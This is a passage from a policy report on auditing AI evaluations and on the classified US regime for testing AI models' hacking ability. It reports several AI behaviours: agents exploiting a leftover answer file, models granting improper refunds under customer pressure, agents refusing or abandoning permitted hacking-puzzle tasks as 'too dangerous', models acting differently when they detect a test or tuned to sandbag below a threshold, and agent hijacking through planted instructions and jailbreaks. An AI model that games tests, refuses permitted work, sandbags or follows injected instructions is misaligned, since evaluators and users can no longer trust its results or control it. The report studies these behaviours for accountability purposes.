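The judges caught nearly all of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. GPT-5 caught 23 and wrongly flagged 12, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. A team at Amazon had independently checked the benchmark and found 24 faulty tasks, 20 of which were also on the group's list. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.64. The benchmark clearly had serious problems, but the size of the correction depends on which team did the checking.

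Logs also revealed differences between agents with similar benchmark scores. In 13 of the valid tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, though their overall scores were roughly equal. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but a gap that large would matter to an airline choosing between the two.

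Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict later behaviour, and that an answer file left in the test environment will not exist in real work. They are replying to the objection that an agent which succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. That objection is stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators should count a break-in by a route the designers never considered if the route would work on a real target.

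### Reading logs in seven steps

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several other organisations, sets out a general method for analysing logs. It illustrates the method with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Agents tried each puzzle ten times, making 400 attempts in total, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They could run code in a Linux environment and were not explicitly told that they were being evaluated.

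| Step | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| **1. Define the purpose** | Set out to check whether the evaluation had worked before interpreting its scores |
| **2. Prepare a database** | Removed empty and incomplete runs and put the rest in a common format |
| **3. Explore the logs** | Read low-scoring transcripts and found agents calling steps "too dangerous" or stopping halfway |
| **4. Refine the question** | Narrowed it to whether refusals had caused failures |
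| **5. Build a scanner** | Had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal |
| **6. Validate the scanner** | Compared its labels with a researcher's |
| **7. Use the results** | Counted refusals for each model |

Excluding incomplete runs from this analysis makes sense, but the evaluators still have to keep them, because an auditor may want to know why they were incomplete.

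The researchers first searched for the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. The language-model scanner did much better, choosing the right category for 99.0% of 400 samples. On the simpler question of whether the model had refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the scanner flags, and a perfect scanner scores 1.

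Those figures probably overstate the scanner's performance. Only one researcher supplied the correct labels, and the team tested the revised scanner on the same validation set it had used to improve its definition of an indirect refusal. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using fresh examples for that final check. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner model but credits the scores to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model the team validated. The example counts refusals but does not give a corrected Cybench score.

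When an auditor cannot read every transcript, Dubois and colleagues suggest including in the sample runs that hit a time or token limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and results close to the pass mark. The auditor should also read some transcripts that the scanner did not flag. If 100 of these, chosen at random, contain no refusals, up to about 3% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain one, at 95% confidence.

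Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to count how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs before drawing conclusions about its effect, because a behaviour can occur without changing the score. For example, if every case of attempted cheating comes from a failed run, cheating has not inflated the result.

### Protecting records

Log analysis is of little use if someone with a stake in the score could have rewritten the log. Ghanem and Al-Bander rate auditors' independence partly by grading evidence according to who could falsify it without detection.

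| Grade | Type of record | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | The system's own account of what it did | The system, or anyone with access to the account |
| **1** | Logs that the provider or operator controls | The provider, operator or host |
| **2** | Hashed, append-only logs with an outside witness | A provider that invents entries before hashing them |
| **3** | Signed records from a run inside attested hardware | Someone who defeats the hardware's protection |

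In an append-only log, evaluators add entries but never edit them. Hashes can reveal whether anyone has broken that rule, because changing an entry changes its hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which a program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the hashes from the beginning and looks for the first mismatch. If someone changes the verdict in entry 57 from fail to pass, the recalculated hash for that entry won't match the stored one.

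*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports that this protection took only tens of microseconds per entry. The software detected every change in 2,000 trials that altered, reordered, inserted or deleted entries. Nakrani was testing his own software, but the result is what would be expected from the mathematics.

Someone who controls an entire hash-chained log can alter an entry, recalculate every later hash and produce a new chain with no mismatches. An outside witness can make such changes detectable by keeping a copy of the latest hash. If an agency sends the witness a hash every hour, and someone later rewrites entries that a hash already covers, the new chain will not match the witness's copy. The witness does not need to see the log's contents. If the agency sends the first hash only after the test ends, it could already have changed any entry without detection.

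Web browsers already rely on a similar system, Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It arranges hashes in a tree, so an auditor can check one entry without downloading the whole log. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a proof for a log of 80 million events was only 3 kilobytes.

Even a witnessed log can contain fiction, because an evaluator can make up an output and then hash it. Attestation makes this much harder. The test runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's own operating system cannot read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check it from a distance:

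1. The processor calculates a hash of the code and configuration in the sealed area.
2. The auditor sends a new random number.
3. The processor puts the hash and the number in a report, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved evaluation code.

The random number prevents a cheat from reusing an old report from an honest run. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also hashes and signs each computation's inputs and outputs inside the sealed area to connect the code with a particular score.

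Ghanem and Al-Bander cite *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and Beresford, as an example of grade 3 evidence for a single benchmark run. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes that work as one of the less compute-intensive alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation ran correctly but require too much computing to be practical.

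Verifying a machine by attestation is quick. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an average of 1.16 seconds for a protected processor and AI chip, and its own additions raised this by about 1.3%. Running a whole benchmark inside the sealed area can take far longer, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers it impractical for large models because of limited memory and slower performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that attestation could one day prove that a particular safety evaluation ran and gave a particular result, but says the technology needs more development on AI chips.

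*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that two services for hosted models, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, don't let customers request attested runs through their programming interfaces. A witnessed log is therefore the sensible choice for most agencies. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, attested hardware improved on a witnessed log only when they added the threat of a provider inventing records in advance. Attestation also proves only which code ran, so the hardware will certify a wrong score if a bug in the grading program produces one.

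### Unaltered but incomplete

A record that no one has tampered with can still omit most of what happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes software that protects an agent's log with hashes and an outside record, but states that the software does not guarantee that every event reaches the log.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give a real example from a company that records the contents of public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. No one had altered anything and the hashes were correct, but they covered only the beginning of each page.

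As a remedy, the company proposes that every important record include a declaration of its scope, and Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt this proposal. The declaration covers whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the evaluators excluded and why. For the stopped run in the shipping example, the evaluators would declare that the run did not finish and that a server fault excluded 60 of the 200 items in the set. Without a declaration, a record can support conclusions only about the part that was observed, no matter how well hashes or hardware protect it.

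An evaluator can also declare a false scope. To look for missing runs, an auditor can compare the log with a record the evaluator does not control, such as the provider's bill. If the provider charged for enough use to run 340 items and the log contains 200, the auditor should ask about the other 140.

### Errors in the audit itself

Li and colleagues audited five safety benchmarks and found that their own audit repeatedly produced wrong results. They tested whether each benchmark measures what it claims to by altering the questions and checking how the scores changed. Rewording a question should have little effect on the score, but changing its meaning often should affect it. They used two small open-weight models and 200 items from each benchmark.

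Several errors produced numbers that looked perfectly reasonable:

- **Changes that never arrived.** The team altered the labels on answer options, but for two benchmarks the scoring program built its own prompts and ignored the new labels. The scores stayed the same because the model had seen the same questions.
- **Unreadable answers.** A text-matching rule could read only 44% of one model's answers on one benchmark and marked the rest wrong.
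- **A reversed answer key.** One model scored 99% on a test of social stereotypes, which looked like excellent fairness. The software had treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the model had almost always preferred the stereotype.
- **A faulty repair.** While fixing an earlier bug, the team wrote a scorer that looked for the answer only among the 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither possible answer was there, and the scorer fell back on the same default each time.

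The team also found a flawed calculation of uncertainty and a result that they could not interpret with their method. On BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, changing the people in a question had no effect on one model's answers, which could mean either that the benchmark was broken or that the model was fair.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark qualified as confirmed evidence. Three were unsuitable for the method, three relied on unvalidated scorers, two failed numerical checks and two were only exploratory. No combination could have qualified, because the team required six checks and had not fully implemented two of them, so the result does not show that the benchmarks are bad. The study is small and covers one team's mistakes. Its examples still show how easily an audit can go wrong without anyone noticing, since the team found the faulty repair only by inspecting individual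 probabilities.

Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a history of their errors alongside their results. Each entry would have eight fields:

1. An identifier and the type of error
2. When and how someone found it
3. Which results it affected
4. The misleading number as a reader would have seen it
5. Whether it was there from the start or came from a repair
6. The fix, and a test that would catch the error if it returned
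7. The result before and after the fix
8. Whether the problem is solved, and if not, why

The fourth and seventh fields are the most useful to an agency because they show whether the error could have changed its decision. If an auditor reports no errors, the reason may be careful work or a failure to look for them.

### A common format for reports

Few readers have time for full logs, and the summaries they read instead often leave out essential details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for reporting information about the benchmark, the model and the run. A card gives the exact version of the benchmark, the subset of questions and the scoring rule, rather than just a bare claim such as "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH". It also shows whether the settings needed to repeat the result are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the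 result, and whether it is comparable with other results. Researchers can see the technical details, and officials can choose a plain-language summary.

The group applied the format to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Temperature was missing from 93.9%. For benchmarks that test agents, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing. No benchmark had a link to a preregistered plan.

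For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both outside evaluators and developers had reported, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. Only 1.8% of all pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the group's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, though the threshold does not account for chance variation.

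These figures cover what the group could find in public, largely through the collection that Batzner and colleagues had assembled, so an evaluator may have recorded a setting without publishing it. Some reasoning models also have no adjustable temperature to report. A card can be complete but inaccurate, because the format only checks that fields are filled in. Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades or pass marks. An agency would still need a vendor's records, though it could use a card to decide which ones to request.

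### Cost, trade secrets and sensitive content

Lack of storage space is seldom a good reason to discard logs. If every attempt in the Cybench example had used its full allowance, the 400 attempts would have totaled a billion tokens. At about four characters a token, that is roughly 4 gigabytes of text, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Screenshots or copies of whole computer systems take up much more space, so an agency might reasonably keep those only for the final run and any disputed runs.

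Reading the logs is the main expense. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50,000 hours to get through a billion tokens. A language model priced at $2 per million tokens could read them once for $2,000, but evaluators usually need several passes while they improve their rubric. Critics say the money would be better spent on more test items, and that an LLM judge makes the same kinds of mistakes reading logs as it does grading answers. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a long task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. Their reply is convincing when a score is surprising or nobody has yet examined the benchmark. Once evaluators have read a good sample and found nothing wrong, more test items may well be a better use of the money.

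Developers worry that logs will expose trade secrets, such as the hidden instructions they give a model or its private reasoning. They can partly address this by publishing a hash of the hidden instructions before the test, which lets the auditor later confirm that the run used the same instructions without reading them. *Trusted Model Environment* relies on this method for private inputs. However, the hashes would still match if the instructions were unfair, for example if they told the model to behave differently when it noticed a test. For an important purchase, someone outside the company should read the instructions under a confidentiality agreement.

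Publishing logs can leak test items into training data and expose personal details or working instructions for an attack. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. For classified tests, the agency must decide who is cleared to read the logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every entry and lets the owner reveal entries one at a time, so an auditor can read only the relevant entries and still confirm that nobody has altered the others.

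Evaluators who replace sensitive text with a hash need to add a long random number to the text before hashing it, keep the number secret, and store it safely with the original. Otherwise, if the missing text is one of 50,000 ship names, anyone with the list can hash all 50,000 and see which one matches.

Stronger protection also makes records harder to delete, which can conflict with privacy law. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest limiting this protection to the records the auditor's opinion depends on. In an evaluation, those records include the discarded runs, because an auditor cannot know whether a run matters until someone has looked at it.

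## Can a classified evaluation be checked?

People with security clearances can check a classified evaluation almost as thoroughly as an open one, provided the agency keeps full records and gives them access. The public can check much less, mainly whether the agency changed the test after seeing the results and whether its published figures make sense. The difference became important in the United States in 2026, when the White House put security agencies in charge of a classified test of AI models' hacking ability.

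### Executive Order 14409

The White House issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Section 3 gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, but it is unclear from the wording whether this means setting the threshold, deciding whether each model is covered, or both.

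Some accounts of the order differ from its text. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the government gets access up to 30 days before a model's wider release. In the text, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so the public may get it later. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, which would have given a second team much more time to repeat the tests. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the text gives that task to all the agencies that run the process.

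The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework under which developers hand over their models. It doesn't require anyone to report results to Congress or the public. It also rules out reading Section 3 as a basis for compulsory licensing, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

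An episode ten days after the order gives that argument some support. According to Protect Democracy's court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department used its export-control powers and lifted the controls on June 30. A developer that has seen this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

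### The halt in public reports

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Gizmodo, citing the Journal, reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction.

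Budd wrote to Cairncross and another White House official on June 26, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that public findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology, and welcomed the NSA's involvement.

The halt was only partial, since CAISI and its British partner published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July and the centre has continued to issue draft guidance on methods. On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The administration's AI plan had directed CAISI to study that question and publish the results as appropriate.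 Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain by September 1 why the government had blocked CAISI's assessment reports. The halt continued in November, ABC News reported, and the White House had not answered specific questions about the centre.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, according to an official cited in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went through the final version with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies involved in the process would receive the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

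Protect Democracy's filing summarises what journalists learned from people briefed on the framework. It reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but not open models. During a 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees could use it only in restricted ways. An access log would show who had used the model, but not how anyone had graded its answers. If the restriction on employees is strict, evaluators may lose the developer's help in drawing out the model's capabilities, which could make a danger score too low.

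The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models. The news site Nextgov/FCW reported that the agency was taking a key role in the testing programme, but that the deputy director did not name the participating companies.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. The group argued that the order classifies only the benchmarking method. It also cited an unnamed White House official's remark to Axios that unclassified status didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

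On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite reaching an agreement with the group in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index, which lists a seven-page framework dated July 31, a draft of the executive order, and 28 messages that name trusted partners. The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. So at least part of the framework appears to be classified now, whatever its status in August. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by November 6.

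### The case for secrecy

A detailed test result can help an attacker. Suppose a test shows that a model reliably finds flaws in software that runs power stations, but usually fails to move from the first hacked machine to the next. An attacker who read the result would know which model to use or steal, and at which step to bring in a human expert. Some test items may be dangerous in themselves, because they rely on flaws nobody has fixed or on techniques the NSA uses against foreign networks. If the agency had to publish its items, it could not safely write the most realistic ones.

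A developer that knew the test items and the threshold could train its model to score just below the threshold, avoiding the designation while keeping most of the model's dangerous ability. The items also lose their value as a blind test once developers have seen them.

Companies also share more in confidence. The order provides for nondisclosure and the protection of intellectual property. A developer that feared publicity could stay out, and the government would then learn less about its model than it does now. Publishing the names of trusted partners could also harm them. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, and attackers would learn from a public list which companies had early access to a powerful hacking tool.

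Secrecy also carries security risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

These arguments strongly support withholding test items, transcripts and detailed results for a dangerous model, but give much weaker support for withholding the general rules. An attacker would gain little from knowing which officials conduct a review or how a company can appeal against a mistake.

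### The case against secrecy

Outside experts cannot repeat a secret test or find its mistakes, as they can with a public benchmark. A grading program that wrongly rejects a successful attack may do so for every model, so several dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

The public also cannot tell how much the programme covers. The Congressional Research Service points out that the programme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The public could see all of these problems, at least in outline, if the programme were open.

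Secrecy makes political pressure harder to detect. If a manager softens a finding, staff who object cannot show outsiders the original. It would also be hard for outsiders to notice if an administration published only the findings that suited it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests already undermines trust in its oversight of AI. In a joint letter in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

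Another concern is that secrecy gives large companies a commercial advantage. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they have read the rules and their smaller rivals have not. Stan adds that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers may lose little if the framework does exclude open models. A small company with a closed model is worse off, because it has to plan a release without knowing what the government will ask for.

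### Outside assessors with clearances

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed two changes that would leave the tests classified. It objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The Pentagon would therefore appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are private, non-profit or university-run bodies that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, divides the work similarly.

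The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, so they could probably start sooner than a new body. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, and the Federation argues that they therefore have no stake in whether a given model gets the designation. It concedes that another layer of assessment would take time and money.

But the centres depend on government money, and some depend on the agency they would be checking. The NSA sponsors one of the centres the Federation suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. It would be independent of the developers but hardly of the NSA. A laboratory funded by another department, such as the Energy Department, would be a better choice.

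The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified and complain if the government turned it down unfairly. The public could not check whether the government had followed the criteria without knowing who the partners were. An inspector with access to the names could check this and publish only the number of exceptions.

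### Ways to check a secret result

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **A second cleared team re-runs the test** | Another team gets the same score, within error | Whether the items measure the real danger |
| **Inspectors, auditors or congressional staff read the logs** | The agency followed its plan and reported what it recorded | Whether the record is complete, and whether a new run would agree |
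| **An ally repeats the test** | The result does not depend on one government's staff | Whether both governments share the same mistaken assumptions |
| **The agency publishes a hash of the items in advance** | The items have not changed since that date | Whether the items are sound and the reported score is true |
| **The agency publishes its method and error bars** | The method is reasonable and the figures are consistent | Whether the agency did what it described |
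| **The agency runs an unclassified twin of the test** | The shared software and grading rules work | Whether results on the twin predict classified results |

Nuclear weapons work provides a good precedent for having a second cleared team check an evaluation. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so its weapons laboratories assess warheads through calculations and other experiments. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's classified work. In 2006 JASON, a group of outside scientists who advise the government, reviewed the laboratories' research on how plutonium ages and published an unclassified summary. The public learned the conclusion and who had checked it without seeing the weapons data.

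A second team can reproduce the first team's result even if their scores fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and two teams each run the same 100 items once, scoring 46% and 54%. If half of the variance in the results comes from the model's inconsistency on the same item, that inconsistency alone could make the scores differ by up to about 10 points. The 8-point gap is within that range, so the second run has reproduced the first. The agency needs a rule for such cases before testing starts. In a danger test, it could treat the model as covered if either team's score exceeds the threshold.

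The 30-day window also limits what a second team can do. A full evaluation at METR takes at least one to two weeks, so two teams working one after the other would have little time to settle a disagreement. They could work in parallel, or the developer could preserve the tested version so the second team can finish after the release. A late result could not prevent the release, but it could expose a fault in the test before the next model arrives.

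Auditors who read the records can discover that little evidence supports a confident claim. In 1992 the US Army claimed that its Patriot missiles had succeeded in over 70% of their engagements in Saudi Arabia during the Gulf War. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot engagements. GAO could not determine the true success rate because nobody had collected the necessary data. Auditors of a classified AI test would have the same problem if the agency had kept only pass or fail results.

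GAO has also shown that auditors can report on secret tests without exposing them. In 2018 it reviewed cybersecurity tests of American weapons and reported that testers had routinely found critical flaws in nearly all the systems under development, but it left out details that would have identified the weak systems. Auditors of AI evaluations could similarly report how many they had examined and how many contained serious errors.

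The auditors need access, expertise and job security. GAO has had long-running disputes with intelligence agencies over access, and few congressional staff have both the clearance and the technical knowledge to judge a hacking transcript. An inspector general works inside the agency's department and usually has easier access, but President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. Sending the same report to committee members from both parties would make an unwelcome finding harder to suppress.

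An ally is less exposed to American politics. The Kimi K3 assessment is only a partial precedent, because CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute carried it out together and neither repeated the other's work. It was also politically easier, because neither government had reason to protect a Chinese company. To repeat a classified test of an American model, Britain would need the developer's cooperation and probably Washington's approval. Protect Democracy says the White House has refused to disclose whether any foreign government is a trusted partner.

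Britain and the United States have exchanged classified information about nuclear weapons under a 1958 agreement, so sharing secrets this sensitive would not be new. If an ally re-runs the American test items, it can confirm the score. If it writes new items from its own intelligence and reaches the same conclusion, the finding is less likely to depend on one agency's choice of items. An ally that relies heavily on American intelligence may be reluctant to say it disagrees, so the two governments should agree beforehand on who will receive its findings.

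Publishing a hash takes almost no effort. Before testing the first model, the agency could put the items, the grading program and the threshold in one file, add a long random number and publish the file's hash. An inspector could later recalculate the hash to confirm that the agency had not moved the threshold to spare a favoured company. The prototype PeerBench already uses hashes this way for its tests. An agency could still cheat by publishing hashes for five different tests and later revealing only the file for the one that gave the result it wanted. It should therefore publish the name of the evaluation with each hash and let the inspector open all the files.

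An agency can also describe its method and uncertainty without releasing any test items. Suppose it reports that a model solved 62% of 180 unpublished tasks, with one attempt at each and no safeguards. An outsider can calculate that the 95% confidence interval should run from about 55% to 69%. If the agency claims a margin of two points, it has made a mistake or is describing something other than performance on similar tasks. The Pentagon's operational test office publishes unclassified annual summaries of weapons tests without the sensitive details. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro likewise gave scores for benchmarks with unpublished items. For a very dangerous model, the agency might keep the score secret and publish only its method and its grader's error rate.

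An unclassified twin uses the same software, grading rules and statistics as the classified test, but with harmless items. For hacking, the twin could use flaws that software companies have already fixed, as ExploitBench does. The WMDP benchmark, released in 2024, similarly uses public multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking. Outsiders can run the twin, and any bug they find in the shared software will also be in the classified version.

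The agency could run ten models on both tests and publish the correlation between the scores, to show how well the public twin predicts results on the secret test. Ten models is a small sample, so a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. The correlation may also weaken over time, because developers can tune their models to the twin. The agency would notice this when a model did much better on the twin than on the secret test, and could then write a new twin.

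## How well do published government evaluations meet these requirements?

Published government evaluations usually describe the models, servers and settings well enough for another team to attempt the same tests. They rarely include the logs, or evidence that anyone checked the LLM judges, so readers have to take much of the grading on trust.

The fullest public record concerns Chinese models. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and tested Kimi K2 Thinking that November. It followed with evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in 2026. Japan's AI Safety Institute later ran GLM-5.3 on a benchmark that CAISI had also used, so the two governments' results can be compared.

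### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, a mix of public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. It ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, so the company could not change them during the tests. The results therefore apply to the downloadable models and may not hold for DeepSeek's online service.

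According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use, but it compared them with only one American model, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

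The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow such instructions. The announcement gives only this ratio, which could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That difference matters most to a business building a service on the model, because a determined attacker can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model.

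### Measurement or advocacy

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation made it clear that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His department oversees CAISI and also promotes American AI. The President's AI plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, called the evaluation a political attack disguised as science in an October 2025 essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft, and that people can run the models on their own computers. But CAISI alleged none of these things in its announcement. It reported that outsiders could easily trick the models, which can be true even if the developer is honest. Hartford's point about private computers is a better answer to Lutnick's general warning about foreign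 AI than to CAISI's scores.

Some of CAISI's choices in the evaluation did favour one conclusion. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. The announcement describes no matching test for misleading claims that favour the US government, so the test could find bias only in China's favour. CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, only that month.

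CAISI's later findings are harder to dismiss as advocacy because they include results favourable to Chinese models. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July it reported that public hijacking attacks had never succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

CAISI's choice of what to publish is a more serious concern. It also tests American models by agreement with their developers, but all the evaluations of named models in NIST's list of the centre's news since September 2025 concern Chinese ones. There are innocent reasons for this, since American developers share unreleased models in confidence and nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model. Still, the published evaluations use American models mainly as comparisons that make Chinese models look weak. A higher score on a test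 of hacking ability means a more dangerous model, so the same figures could have supported a warning about American models.

### GLM-5.2, July 2026

CAISI published a more detailed evaluation of GLM-5.2 on July 17, a month after it was reportedly ordered to stop publishing such reports. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in overall ability, and to Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in hacking ability. The table shows six of the nine capability benchmarks. Scores are percentages, and the ± figures are one standard error, so a 95% interval is about twice as wide.

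| Benchmark | Items | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ExploitBench** (attacks on browser software) | 41, public | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| **CTF-Archive-Diamond** (hacking puzzles) | 285, public | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| **PortBench** (rewriting programs) | Private | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
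| **SWE-bench Verified** (bug fixing) | 489, public | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| **GPQA-Diamond** (science) | Public | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| **OTIS-AIME 2025** (mathematics) | 30, public | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |

Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI printed this claim next to its own results and disputed it, noting that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark whose items no outsiders have seen.

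CAISI took care not to disadvantage the Chinese model. It used the settings that Z.ai recommends, and it used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it. It ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appears to serve that version to customers. To check its set-up, it first reproduced the scores that Z.ai had published for two benchmarks. Few outside evaluators document how they hosted a model this well.

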